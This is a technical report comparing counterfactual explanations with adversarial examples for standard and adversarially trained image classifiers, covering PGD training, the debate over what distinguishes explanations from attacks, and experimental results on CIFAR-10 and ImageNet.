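# Counterfactual Explanations of Adversarially Robust Classifiers: Semantic Content, Validity and Plausibility

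## Counterfactual explanations and adversarial training

A counterfactual explanation of a classifier's decision is a changed version of the input that the same classifier assigns to a different class. If a classifier labels a photograph "dog", one way to ask why is to ask what would have to be different for the label to be "cat". The counterfactual is the altered photograph, and the edit is the pixel-by-pixel difference between it and the original. A person can learn something about how the classifier distinguishes cats from dogs from an edit that gives the animal pointed ears, but very little from a faint speckle over the whole image, even though both edits change the label.

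Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed counterfactual explanations for people subject to automated decisions. In their example, a rejected loan applicant learns that an income of £30,000 led to the refusal and that £45,000 would have secured the loan. The applicant does not need to know the model's internals, which may include millions of parameters.

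### Searching for a counterfactual

To a classifier, an image is a list of numbers $x$, one for each colour at each pixel. The images in CIFAR-10, a standard benchmark with ten classes, measure 32 by 32 pixels in three colours, which makes 3,072 numbers. Wachter and colleagues keep the weights $w$ of the trained classifier $f_w$ fixed and look for a new input $x'$ that solves

$$\arg\min_{x'}\,\max_{\lambda}\;\lambda\,\bigl(f_w(x')-y'\bigr)^2+d(x,x').$$

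Here $y'$ is the desired output. The first term is the squared gap between the classifier's output and $y'$, and minimising it moves $x'$ towards the target class. The second term is the distance from the original input, which is smallest when $x'$ is the original photograph itself. Without this second term, any picture that the classifier labels "cat" would do. The number $\lambda$ sets the weight of the first term relative to the second. In practice, one maximises over $\lambda$ by solving for $x'$, then raising $\lambda$ and solving again until the output is close enough to the target.

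The solving works much like the training of a neural network, with the roles of weights and input exchanged. In training, gradient descent computes how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight, then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. In the counterfactual search the weights stay put and the pixels move:

$$x'\;\leftarrow\;x'-\eta\,\nabla_{x'}\Bigl[\lambda\,\bigl(f_w(x')-y'\bigr)^2+d(x,x')\Bigr],$$

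where $\eta$ is the step size. The search can get stuck at a point that is only locally best, so Wachter and colleagues start it from several random inputs and keep the best result. They used Adam, a common variant of gradient descent, but report that any optimiser able to train the network seems to work about equally well.

The choice of distance matters much more. In one experiment, they trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score, then asked what would bring a student's predicted score to the average. For one slightly above-average student, with a grade average of 3.1 and an exam score of 39.0, plain squared distance gave a counterfactual with a grade average of 1.5 and an exam score of 38.4. When they scaled each variable by its spread in the data, the same student's counterfactual had a grade average of 3.0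 and an exam score of 34.0. They recommend adding up the absolute changes, each divided by the typical spread of that feature. This tends to leave most features unchanged, so the explanation is short enough to read.

Later work mostly keeps this structure. Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Training*, write the general objective as

$$\min_{x'}\;\mathrm{loss}\bigl(M(x'),y^{+}\bigr)+\lambda\,\mathrm{reg}(x'),$$

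where $M$ is the classifier, $y^{+}$ is the target class, the loss is usually cross-entropy (the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the target), and $\mathrm{reg}$ is a penalty, in the simplest case the distance from the original. Note that $\lambda$ has moved to the other term. A large $\lambda$ now means a small edit, whereas in the 2017 formula it means a strong pull towards the target.

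### Adversarial examples and the size of a change

Four years before the loan example, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) ran almost the same search for a different reason in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They looked for the smallest change to an image that would make a network assign it a chosen label, by minimising a weighted sum of the size of the change and the loss towards that label. They found a change that was hard to see for every network and image they tried. In one set of images, AlexNet, an image classifier, labelled every altered picture "ostrich".

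They named such inputs adversarial examples. To qualify, an input must change the classifier's answer while its true class stays the same. Augustin, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability*, make the second condition explicit by requiring that an oracle, a judge who is always right, would still place the altered image in its original class without hesitation. Wachter and colleagues had already called the smallest adversarial perturbation "a counterfactual by a different name".

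How slight a change is depends on how one measures it. Two norms cover nearly all of this work. For an edit $\delta$ with entries $\delta_i$,

$$\|\delta\|_2=\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i\delta_i^2}\,,\qquad\|\delta\|_\infty=\max_i|\delta_i|.$$

The $\ell_2$ norm of a change to an image is its straight-line length, and the $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single value. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 8/255 lets every value move by up to eight of the 255 brightness steps at the same time. An $\ell_2$ limit of 0.5 applies to all the changes combined, so one value can move by half its full range if the others stay fixed, or all 3,072 can move by about 0.009 each, a little over two brightness steps.

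Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used a linear model to give a simple partial explanation of why such small changes can matter. The model multiplies each of $n$ inputs by a weight and adds up the results, where the weights have average magnitude $m$. Shifting every input by $\epsilon$ in whichever direction raises the sum increases the output by $\epsilon m n$, while the $\ell_\infty$ size of the change is still only $\epsilon$. With thousands of pixels, many imperceptible changes add up to one large effect. The same method also works on deep networks, which they argued behave linearly enough for it to do so.

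Researchers measure resistance to such changes by robust accuracy, the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly and that no allowed change can push into another class. They cannot try every allowed change, so published figures come from sets of strong attacks and are upper bounds on the true robust accuracy. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, report that a standard CIFAR-10 network has 94.78% accuracy on unaltered test images but 0% robust accuracy at an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 8/255.

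### Training against the worst case

Adversarial training is the most widely used remedy. Its standard form comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, who replaced the usual goal, a low average loss on the training data, with a low average loss on the worst nearby version of the training data:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Bigl[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Bigr].$$

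Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $y$ for the correct label, $L$ for the loss and $\epsilon$ for the training radius. The inner maximisation is an attack on the current network, and the outer minimisation adjusts the weights to minimise the loss under that attack.

Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so Mądry and colleagues approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD). On CIFAR-10 they used an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 8 on the 0–255 brightness scale, with seven attack steps of size 2. A training step on one photograph of a dog runs as follows.

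1. The attack begins at a random point near the photograph, with each pixel value at most 8 away from its original.
2. The procedure computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels and moves every value by 2 in the direction that makes "dog" less probable.
3. If a value has strayed more than 8 from where it began, the procedure sets it back to the limit. This is the projection. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the attack has made seven moves.
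4. The network then trains on the resulting image with the label "dog" unchanged: the procedure computes the gradient with respect to the weights and updates them to lower the loss.

In symbols, one pass through steps 2 and 3 is

$$x^{k+1}=\Pi\Bigl(x^{k}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\bigl(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{k},y)\bigr)\Bigr),$$

with step size $\alpha$ and projection $\Pi$. For an $\ell_2$ radius the projection is a rescaling: if the edit has grown longer than $\epsilon$, the procedure shrinks it to length $\epsilon$ and keeps its direction. (The inner loop climbs the loss, so "ascent" would be the accurate word, as Cevher (2024) points out in lecture notes on the method. The older name has stuck.) Seven attack steps mean seven extra gradient computations for every ordinary one, which makes the training roughly eight times as expensive.

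Step 4 may not make progress on the min-max problem, since each weight update also changes which attack is worst. Danskin's theorem guarantees progress when the loss is smooth and the attack is the worst one. Neither condition holds for real networks, so Mądry and colleagues rely on experiments, in which the loss under attack fell steadily during training. They also found that the attack used in training must be strong. Networks trained at large radii against a single gradient step learned to handle that attack but had no resistance to PGD.

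Their best CIFAR-10 network labelled 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly, and 45.8% under a 20-step attack. The best CIFAR-10 model listed in *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) is much stronger, with 93.6% ordinary and 75.28% robust accuracy at the same radius, but it still misclassifies about one image in four under attack. Bunzel also compared 186 adversarially trained models with standard models of the same or a closely related architecture. The adversarially trained models' ordinary accuracy was on average 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points lower, depending on the dataset and norm. Robustness is therefore a matter of degree, and a robust classifier is in practice a different and somewhat less accurate classifier than the standard one it might stand in for.

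### Training radius and edit budget

Augustin and colleagues pose the counterfactual question with a fixed allowance in place of a distance penalty. For an original image $x$ and target class $t$, they search for

$$x^{(t)}=\arg\max_{\|z-x\|_2\le\epsilon}\;\hat p_t(z),$$

the image $z$ within distance $\epsilon$ to which the classifier gives the highest probability of class $t$. PGD solves this problem too, once it climbs the probability of "cat" instead of the loss on "dog".

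The $\epsilon$ in this formula is an edit budget, the maximum distance the search may move the input to change its label. The training radius, which shares the symbol, is the distance within which the label should stay the same. On CIFAR-10, Augustin and colleagues trained classifiers at $\ell_2$ radii of 0.25 and 0.5 and then searched for counterfactuals with budgets from 0.5 to 3. Most of these edits lie well outside the region that the training attacks covered.

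Counterfactual searches on robust classifiers have to go beyond the training radius. If adversarial training had succeeded completely, a search within that radius would find no "cat" near any correctly labelled dog. One of the paper's classifiers, trained at radius 0.5, had 90.8% ordinary accuracy, 70.4% robust accuracy at 0.5 and 38.2% at 1.0, so most of its correct labels could be changed only by edits larger than the radius. The training objective penalises changes of label only close to the training images, so it does not directly determine what a robust classifier's edits look like at a budget of 3.

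### What makes a counterfactual good

Researchers judge counterfactuals mainly by their validity, distance from the original input, plausibility and faithfulness. A counterfactual is valid if the classifier assigns it to the target class. It is plausible if it resembles real members of that class. For a loan applicant, this means having finances like those of people who repaid their loans. A counterfactual is faithful if it reflects what the classifier has learned about the data. A plausible counterfactual may not be faithful, because the classifier may have learned something that no realistic input would show. Altmeyer and colleagues warn that a method can produce plausible counterfactuals for a model that is also highly vulnerable to implausible ones.

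### Two meanings of "robust"

Much of the literature on "robust counterfactual explanations" concerns the robustness of the explanation rather than of the classifier. Jiang, Leofante and colleagues (2024) survey this work in *Robust Counterfactual Explanations in Machine Learning* and illustrate it with a loan example. A bank rejects an applicant who earns £50,000, and the counterfactual shows that an income of £55,000 would have been enough. The applicant gets the rise and applies again, but the bank has meanwhile retrained its model on new data, and the new model rejects the application. A counterfactual $x'$ is robust to model changes if a slightly changed model $M'$ gives the same output for it as the original model $M$, so that $M'(x')=M(x')$. Other definitions require the counterfactual to remain valid across several equally accurate models, to remain valid when it is followed imprecisely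 (with a salary of £55,100, say), or to stay stable when the original input changes a little.

*A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (Kostrzewa, Zieba and Stefanowski, 2026) steers counterfactuals towards realistic regions where an ensemble of classifiers agrees. Robustness in that paper is a property of the explanation, whereas in adversarial training it is a property of the classifier. Neither kind guarantees the other, because retraining can invalidate a counterfactual for a robust classifier, and a standard classifier can have counterfactuals that remain valid after retraining. In this report, "robust" always describes a classifier that resists attack.

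### One search, two classifiers

Suppose someone trains two networks of the same design on the same photographs, one in the ordinary way and one adversarially, and then runs the same search on both for edits that turn the same photograph of a dog into a "cat". Altmeyer and colleagues give an intuitive reason to expect better edits from the adversarially trained network: adversarial training makes a network unlearn its sensitivity to meaningless changes, which rules out many implausible counterfactuals.

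A classifier that resists small changes does not necessarily draw its class boundaries where people do. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) generated images on which pairs of robust classifiers confidently disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. On images built to make it disagree with another classifier, each of the four classifiers tested matched individual people's choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, which is about chance. The majority choice of the other participants matched them at least 85% of the time. The images were a deliberately severe test, so these figures do not carry over to ordinary photographs.

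## What separates a counterfactual explanation from an adversarial example

Two different edits to a 32-by-32 photograph of a dog can each change a standard classifier's label to "cat". The noise edit shifts each of the image's 3,072 values up or down by four brightness steps, a change too faint to see. The ear edit repaints about 30 pixels (90 values) to give the dog pointed ears. Most people would call the ear edit an explanation and the noise edit an attack, but it is hard to say why, because the same search method can produce both.

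Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, call this an apparent paradox. Written out in full, it consists of four claims:

1. A counterfactual explanation presents the input closest to the original that the classifier assigns to a chosen other class.
2. An adversarial example solves the same problem. In symbols, both are $\arg\min_{x'} d(x,x')$ subject to $f_w(x')=y'\neq y$.
3. If two procedures solve the same problem, then either both outputs explain the classifier's decision or neither does.
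4. Counterfactual explanations explain decisions. Adversarial examples only show that someone can fool the classifier.

These claims cannot all be true. Most replies add a condition, missing from the formula in claim 2, that only one of the two edits meets. Another option is to give up claim 4 and accept that the noise edit explains something.

### How similar the outputs are

Practical methods differ in their loss functions and stopping rules, so a shared formula does not guarantee similar results. Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, compared the outputs directly, starting with a case simple enough to solve by hand. Let the classifier's score be linear, $f(x)=w^{\top}x+b$, with the class boundary at zero. Let $s$ be the score the search aims for and $m=s-f(x)$ the gap to close. With squared $\ell_2$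 distance, the search of Wachter and colleagues minimises $(f(x')-s)^2+\lambda\|x'-x\|_2^2$, and setting the gradient to zero gives the edit

$$\delta_{\text{CE}}=\frac{m}{\lambda+\|w\|_2^2}\,w.$$

Two standard attacks also move the input along $w$, so all three edits differ only in length. The Carlini–Wagner attack minimises the distance plus $c$ times a loss that is zero once the label flips, and its edit is $c\,w$ as long as the input has not crossed the boundary. DeepFool steps straight to the boundary with the edit $-\frac{f(x)}{\|w\|_2^2}\,w$.

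As $\lambda\to0$, the counterfactual edit tends to $\frac{m}{\|w\|_2^2}\,w$. This limit is the Carlini–Wagner edit if $c=m/\|w\|_2^2$, and the DeepFool edit if $s=0$, which places the target on the boundary. For any positive $\lambda$, the counterfactual closes only a fraction $\|w\|_2^2/(\lambda+\|w\|_2^2)$ of the gap, so the equivalence holds in the limit but not at every setting. For a neural network, the result is only a local approximation.

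The experiments used census data and records of defendants considered for bail and of credit applicants. For each person in the census and bail datasets, Pawelczyk and colleagues ranked the features by how much each method changed them, then correlated the rankings. A correlation of 1 means that two methods gave the same ranking. Between the counterfactual search and the two attacks above, the correlation averaged 0.88 to 0.97. They also compared two methods that search through a generative model, one designed for explanation (C-CHVAE) and one for attack (NAE), and found 0.90 to 1.00. When they paired an explanation method of one type with an attack of the other type, the correlation fell to between 0.57 and 0.86. The rankings therefore depended much more on the search technique than on whether the method was designed to explain or to attack.

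Some of this agreement comes from the set-up. All the methods used the $\ell_2$ norm and could change every feature, and the two generative methods have identical objectives when they share a generator and hold no feature fixed. All the data were tabular. The experiments show that the search itself does not make its output an explanation, but they do not show that explainers and attackers would choose the same settings.

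Recent work on graph networks supports the same conclusion. These classifiers label the nodes of a network (accounts in a social network, say) partly by their connections, and a counterfactual explanation typically lists connections whose removal would change the label. *Quantitative Assessment of GNN Counterfactual Explanation Robustness and Reproducibility under Adversarial Influence* (Mohammadi, Müller and colleagues, 2025) compared five explanation methods with two attacks. It found the attacks competitive at explaining node labels, and better in some tasks. To make the comparison fair, the researchers first had to stop one attack, Nettack, from adding connections, since the explanation methods mostly remove them. This extends to graph data the finding that the different purposes of the two searches have little effect on the output once both may make the same changes.

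### Distance and possible inputs

Wachter and colleagues knew that their method resembled an adversarial attack and gave two ways to distinguish counterfactuals from adversarial examples. One is the distance function. Work on adversarial examples mostly uses norms that favour tiny changes to many variables, whereas they recommend the sum of absolute changes, which favours larger changes to a few.

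This choice can matter for the two dog edits. Suppose the ear edit changes each of its 90 values by 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. The table leaves out the division by each feature's spread and adds two more edits for comparison.

| Edit | Values changed | Sum of absolute changes | $\ell_2$ norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ears | 90, by 0.4 each | 36 | 3.8 |
| Noise, four brightness steps | 3,072 | 48 | 0.87 |
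| Noise, two brightness steps | 3,072 | 24 | 0.43 |
| One pixel, changed completely | 3 | 3 | 1.7 |

The four-step noise is much smaller than the ears under the $\ell_2$ norm, but larger when measured by the sum of absolute changes. If two steps of noise are enough to change the classifier's output to "cat", the noise is smaller on both measures. A change to a single pixel is also smaller on both, and Browne and Swift cite experiments by Su and colleagues in which changing one pixel was enough, in most cases, to push an image into at least one wrong class. One odd pixel doesn't show what the classifier treats as a cat. A sparse edit to a loan application is readable because each entry already has a meaning, but sparsity can't give meaning to entries that have none, such as single pixels.

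The other way to distinguish the two is by whether the edited image could occur. Wachter and colleagues borrow the idea of a "closest possible world" from philosophy: a counterfactual should describe the smallest change to the world that would have altered the outcome. They argue that adversarial images do not come from the space of real images and so describe no possible world. This does separate the two edits, because a camera could record a dog with pointed ears but would not record the dog with exactly that noise pattern. Browne and Swift reply that people have printed adversarial images, photographed the prints with cheap cameras and still fooled the classifier. Those images are man-made, but they exist, and a classifier may receive them as input.

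A stronger objection comes from adversarial examples on the data manifold, the small region of input space in which realistic inputs lie. NAE, the attack in the comparison above, looks for them there. A generative model $G$ turns a short code $z$ into a realistic image, and a companion network $I$ finds the code of a given photograph. The attack then searches among codes instead of pixels:

$$z^{*}=\arg\min_{z}\|z-I(x)\|\quad\text{subject to}\quad h(G(z))\neq h(x),$$

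where $h(x)$ is the label that the classifier gives to $x$. Every candidate comes out of the generator, so if the generator is good, every candidate looks like a photograph. The result might be the same dog with a slightly lighter coat, which is entirely possible and plainly still a dog, but which the classifier calls a cat. Restricting the search to possible inputs brings the original puzzle back, because C-CHVAE solves this same problem in order to explain.

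Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics*, accept this objection and give up possibility as the criterion, but they keep distance. In their view, the usual metrics fail because they track pixels or the fragile features of standard classifiers, and a metric built from the internal features of robust vision models can distinguish counterfactuals from adversarial examples. The metric probably can't do this alone. A change that nobody can see should count as small on any measure that matches human perception, so a search for the smallest change would still find it. Zaher and colleagues claim success only for a search that is "guided appropriately". Theirs stays within a generator's images and starts from a real example of the target class, a choice they call critical. Their distinction therefore depends on the generator and the starting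 point as well as the metric.

### The meaning of what changes

Browne and Swift argue that the difference lies in the variables being changed. Wachter and colleagues' examples change income, grade average or body-mass index, and a person can understand such a change even when it discredits the decision. If changing an applicant's race would change a hiring model's decision, that counterfactual explains the decision and gives a reason to reject it. Most deep networks work on raw data, such as pixels. The redness of one pixel has no meaning to a person, so the same computation produces a vector that no one can interpret as a reason.

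Applied strictly, this criterion makes both dog edits adversarial examples, since both change pixels. Browne and Swift doubted that a search over pixels could find the things a person would consider relevant, because these are spread across many pixels in no fixed arrangement. Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, gives counterexamples in both directions. Some methods produce meaningful counterfactuals for images without using any higher-level concepts from inside the model. Attacks also exist on data in which every column has a plain meaning. For example, a loan applicant might get approval by claiming two more pets than she has.

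A better version of the criterion is whether a person can recognise what the edit as a whole depicts. The ear edit then passes and the noise edit fails, which matches the common intuition. But this version concerns the person as much as the classifier. It tests whether people can understand anything from the edit, but not whether what they understand is the reason for the classifier's answer.

Browne and Swift looked for meaning in the network's hidden units. If researchers knew what each unit stood for, they could explain that the network classified an image as "building" because its hubcap unit was barely active, and would have classified it as "car" if that unit had been more active. When Browne and Swift wrote, only a few units had such clear meanings. They cite one that responded to many kinds of sports ball, but also one that responded to cats, foxes and cars.

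### The true class

Freiesleben argues that an adversarial example must be misclassified, whereas a counterfactual need not be. The argument uses an imaginary classifier that is right about every input that has a true class. If one starts from a handwritten 3 and searches for the nearest input that this classifier labels "9", the result will be a picture that really is a 9. The classifier therefore has counterfactuals but no adversarial examples, so the two concepts must differ.

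A counterfactual is the closest input to the original that the classifier labels differently, whether the new label is right or wrong. An adversarial example doesn't have to be the closest such input, only within some distance $\epsilon$ of the original, but its label must be wrong.

The noise edit is adversarial on this definition because the picture still shows a dog. Whether the ear edit is adversarial depends on what people see. If the new ears make them see a cat, the classifier's answer is correct. But many dogs have pointed ears, so people might still see a dog. In that case "cat" is a mistake and the ear edit is adversarial too, provided $\epsilon$ is large enough to include it. Either way, the edit shows equally clearly that the classifier relies on ears.

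Even more oddly, the closeness requirement means that the ear edit is not a counterfactual under the $\ell_2$ norm, because the noise edit is smaller, while the noise edit may be one. Freiesleben insists on the closest input because unnecessary changes can mislead. Suppose a rejected applicant sees an accepted version of her application with a higher salary and a different gender, although the higher salary alone would have been enough. She will conclude that her gender counted against her. A looser search can pick up unnecessary changes like this, and an image with new ears may contain many. Still, Freiesleben treats closeness as the less important requirement and allows that a somewhat more distant input may be a relevant explanation.

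A misclassified edit can still explain a decision, and Freiesleben does not claim otherwise. He роughly defines adversarial examples as misclassified counterfactuals with a looser limit on distance, and considers them useful for finding bugs and contesting decisions. Misclassification also can't be judged without a true class, which some decisions lack. Browne and Swift observe that a model that predicts a house price can be right or wrong, but a model that decides who gets a loan creates the outcome itself. A refused applicant never gets the chance to repay, so there is no outcome to check the refusal against.

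Freiesleben's account helps explain why the same method produces readable advice for loan applications but noise for photographs. Training images cover a tiny part of a very large input space, and images of different classes lie far apart in it. The nearest input that the classifier labels differently is therefore likely to be unlike anything in the training data, where the classifier is unreliable. Tabular data has fewer variables with simpler dependencies, and a search that changes only a few variables tends to leave those dependencies intact. Researchers also often add constraints that keep the result close to real records.

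### The size of the change

Altmeyer and colleagues use a simpler rule and explicitly set it against Freiesleben's. They needed adversarial examples while training a classifier on its own counterfactuals, and took them from the counterfactual search itself. If $\Delta_t$ is the edit after $t$ steps of the search, they use the edit from step

$$t_\varepsilon=\max\{t:\|\Delta_t\|_\infty<\varepsilon\},$$

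the last one at which no single feature has moved by as much as $\varepsilon$. Up to that point the unfinished counterfactual counts as an adversarial example. It counts as a finished explanation once the classifier gives the target class a high enough probability.

With $\varepsilon$ at 8/255, this rule sorts the two dog edits as most people would, because the noise moves every value by 4/255 and the ears move some by 0.4. But it handles other cases poorly. Changing one pixel from black to white is well over the limit, so it doesn't count as adversarial, though it explains as little as the noise. In a loan model, a rise in income from £29,900 to £30,000 may be far below the limit and still be exactly what the applicant needs to know about. An edit can also be both a finished counterfactual and an adversarial example, since a standard classifier may assign "cat" high confidence before any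 pixel has moved by $\varepsilon$. These problems don't matter much for the rule's purpose, which is to supply training examples, but they make size a poor guide to whether an edit explains anything.

### When a noise edit is a true explanation

These criteria measure how sparse, realistic, readable, correct or large an edit is, but not how accurately it describes the classifier, which the noise edit does well. For Wachter and colleagues, a counterfactual explanation describes only what the decision-maker believes, and those beliefs "need not reflect reality". In their example, a man trusts a woman because she is a Capricorn. "If she had been a Leo, he would not have trusted her" correctly explains his trust, even though her star sign is a poor reason for it.

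By the same reasoning, if a standard classifier outputs "cat" once the noise is present, then "with these pixel values it would have output 'cat'" is true, and claim 4 is false as it stands. The noise edit correctly describes the classifier's behaviour whatever the cause of adversarial examples turns out to be. Freiesleben lists several competing accounts. On some of them, the noise takes the image into regions where the classifier has learned nothing reliable, so the edit would reveal a gap in its learning. Ilyas and colleagues argue that the noise contains patterns that do predict the class in the training data, though people do not use them. In that case, the edit would reveal part of what the classifier has learned.

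Browne and Swift would answer that there is no explanation without meaning, and Freiesleben also reserves the word "explanation" for a presentation that a person can understand. That is a reasonable use of the word, since a rejected applicant can do nothing with a list of 3,072 small numbers. But other people can use the fact that invisible noise flips the label. Wachter and colleagues wanted explanations to provide grounds for contesting a decision as well as to help people understand it, and such a flip is a good reason to contest it. A developer who sees only edits to the ears would never learn that noise can flip the label.

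The ear edit may be easy to understand but misleading. A viewer will infer that the classifier labels the edited picture "cat" because of the new ears, when the cause may be faint, unnoticed patterns in the repainted pixels. One could check by painting the ears in several different ways, or by adding the faint pattern without the ears. If the label depends on the pattern, the edit attributes the decision to a feature that the classifier hardly uses.

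When a standard classifier responds to noise, the closest counterfactual tends to be unreadable, but limiting the search to recognisable changes leaves out some of what influences the classifier. Better metrics and generative models can make the counterfactual images clearer, but they don't make the classifier less sensitive to noise. Adversarial training changes the classifier itself. If it removes that sensitivity, the closest counterfactual can be both accurate and readable, though it will explain the retrained classifier rather than the original.

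## What the edits show for standard and adversarially trained image classifiers

Editing a photograph to raise a standard classifier's probability of "cat" covers the image in faint noise, whereas the same search on a robust classifier often adds something that looks like part of a cat. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) reported early on, in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, that when they altered images until a robust classifier got them wrong, visible features of the wrong class appeared. Later researchers compared several kinds of robust classifier and found that the quality of the edits varies a good deal, and that robust accuracy alone doesn't predict this variation.

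### Making images with one classifier

Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) gave the most ambitious early demonstration in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*. For each dataset, they trained one ResNet-50, a common image network, with $\ell_2$ adversarial training. They made every image by running PGD on that network's class scores, without a generative model. To turn horses into zebras, for example, they trained a network only to tell the two apart, then ran 80 steps to raise the "zebra" score of a horse photograph. This changed colours and textures and added stripes. To make an image from scratch, they started from a random blur with the target class's typical colours and ran 60 steps.

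These edits are very large. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so the $\ell_2$ distance between a black and a white image is about 388. The network for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, had a training radius of 3, but the limit on edits was 40 for new pictures and 60 for horses and zebras. One set of examples used a limit of 300, which hardly restricts the search. Such images show what a robust classifier associates with a class, but they are too far from the original to show what would have changed a particular decision.

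Santurkar and colleagues printed random samples and called them diverse and realistic. But in the reviews that NeurIPS (2019) published with the paper, one referee noted that a number of images were very noisy and that some looked like blends of several pictures.

The scores also conflict. The Inception Score is higher when a separate, pretrained classifier labels the pictures with confidence. On ImageNet, the robust classifier's pictures scored 259.0, against 233.1 for BigGAN, a leading image generator at the time. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) uses a pretrained network's internal features to compare the statistics of a set of pictures with those of real photographs, and a lower value is better. BigGAN did much better on this measure, with 7.4 against 36.0. Santurkar and colleagues explain the robust classifier's high Inception Score by noting that its pictures are in effect adversarial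 examples, which often fool other networks too, so the scoring network is likely to be very confident about them. The FID is therefore the better guide of the two.

Another referee's more basic complaint was that the paper attributes its results to robustness without comparing them with results from non-robust networks, even though people had already produced striking class images from ordinary networks. Those earlier methods usually add constraints that favour natural-looking images, so they don't show that a plain search on an ordinary network would work, but the paper didn't test this either.

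### The same budget on different classifiers

Augustin and colleagues made that comparison with their budgeted search, which maximises the probability of the target class within a fixed $\ell_2$ distance of the original. They ran it for 500 steps with Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that sets its own step size. Finding the exact maximum is NP-hard, so the result is the best image the search found.

After the label flips, this search keeps raising the probability of "cat" as far as the limit on the size of the edit allows. It therefore doesn't return the closest "cat" to a photograph of a dog. The advantage is that every classifier has the same limit, so differences between edits come from the classifiers rather than the amount of change allowed. Augustin and colleagues also rescaled each network's outputs first, so that a confidence of 80% corresponded to roughly 80% accuracy on held-out images.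 Without this step, 95% confidence from one network might mean no more than 70% confidence from another.

Besides standard and adversarially trained networks, they tested an energy-based model called JEM. Grathwohl, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, introduced it. An energy-based model gives every image a number, the energy, which is low for likely images and high for unlikely ones. In JEM the classifier's own outputs supply that number. If $f(x)[y]$ is the output for class $y$, then

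$$E(x)=-\log\sum_y \exp\bigl(f(x)[y]\bigr).$$

Training teaches the model the labels, and it also lowers the energy of real images and raises the energy of images the model generates. To generate an image, the model starts from noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels in the direction that lowers the energy, adding a little randomness at each step. Grathwohl and colleagues point out that this training closely resembles adversarial training. Both use gradients to build an image that activates a particular output, then adjust the weights to weaken that image's effect.

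The fourth kind of classifier is their own, RATIO, short for "robustness via adversarial training on in- and out-distribution". It adds a second kind of training image, which the next subsection describes. The table gives results for CIFAR-10. The last column shows the average confidence in the most likely class on images from outside the dataset, such as house numbers and random noise. Lower values are better.

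| Classifier | Accuracy | Robust accuracy, $\ell_2$ radius 0.5 | Confidence on outside images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 96.2% | 0.0% | 62.0% |
| Adversarial training, radius 0.5 | 90.8% | 70.4% | 55.8% |
| Adversarial training, radius 0.25 | 94.0% | 65.0% | 55.2% |
| JEM | 92.8% | 40.5% | 69.7% |
| RATIO, radius 0.25 | 93.5% | 70.5% | 33.9% |

With the standard network, the search reached very high confidence almost at once and produced only high-frequency noise. In edits from the network adversarially trained at radius 0.5 and from the RATIO network, Augustin and colleagues often saw pointed ears on cats, wheels on cars and trucks, antlers on deer, and large eyes on cats and dogs. JEM's edits contained some class features and a lot of noise.

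The features were already visible at an $\ell_2$ distance of about 1.0. Spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, a change of this size is less than five brightness steps per value, so even a small change can be recognisable if the classifier concentrates it in the right places. If an edit of length 1.0 can already give a dog some of the features of a cat, training at a much larger radius may teach the network to call cats dogs. Augustin and colleagues therefore doubt that anyone should enforce robustness beyond 1.0 on CIFAR-10 images.

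The paper measures accuracy but has no score for how recognisable the edits are, so these findings rest on looking at the images. To guard against cherry-picking, it includes a random selection of 48 edits at a budget of 3. These come from the 70 test images that every network misclassified, and each edit pushes the image towards its correct class. The sample is odd because some of the images have the wrong label and most of the others presumably already contain the target class. Bringing out features that are already there should be easier than turning a clear photograph of a dog into a cat. The paper's other examples include edits towards the wrong class, but these also start from images that the networks had already confused.

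### High confidence without class features

Adversarial training constrains a network's outputs only near its training images, so the loss for a CIFAR-10 classifier has no term for a photograph of a teapot, which belongs to none of the dataset's ten classes. The network's confidence on such an image is a by-product of what it learned about dogs, trucks and the other classes, and neural networks tend to be overconfident far from their training data.

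A search that starts from the teapot can therefore reach high confidence in "cat" before anything resembling a cat appears. Augustin and colleagues saw this repeatedly with both adversarial training and JEM. To measure it, they used an attack of radius 1.0 to raise the network's confidence on images from outside CIFAR-10, then checked how often a CIFAR-10 test image still received higher confidence than one of these attacked images. For the network trained adversarially at radius 0.5, this happened about 57% of the time, not much better than chance. For JEM it happened less than 15% of the time, which contradicts its creators' claim that it does not confidently classify nonsensical images.

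RATIO adds a term for such images:

$$\min_f\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim p_{\text{in}}}\Bigl[\max_{\|z-x\|_2\le\epsilon_i}L\bigl(y,\hat p(z)\bigr)\Bigr]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{out}}}\Bigl[\max_{\|z-x\|_2\le\epsilon_o}L\bigl(u,\hat p(z)\bigr)\Bigr].$$

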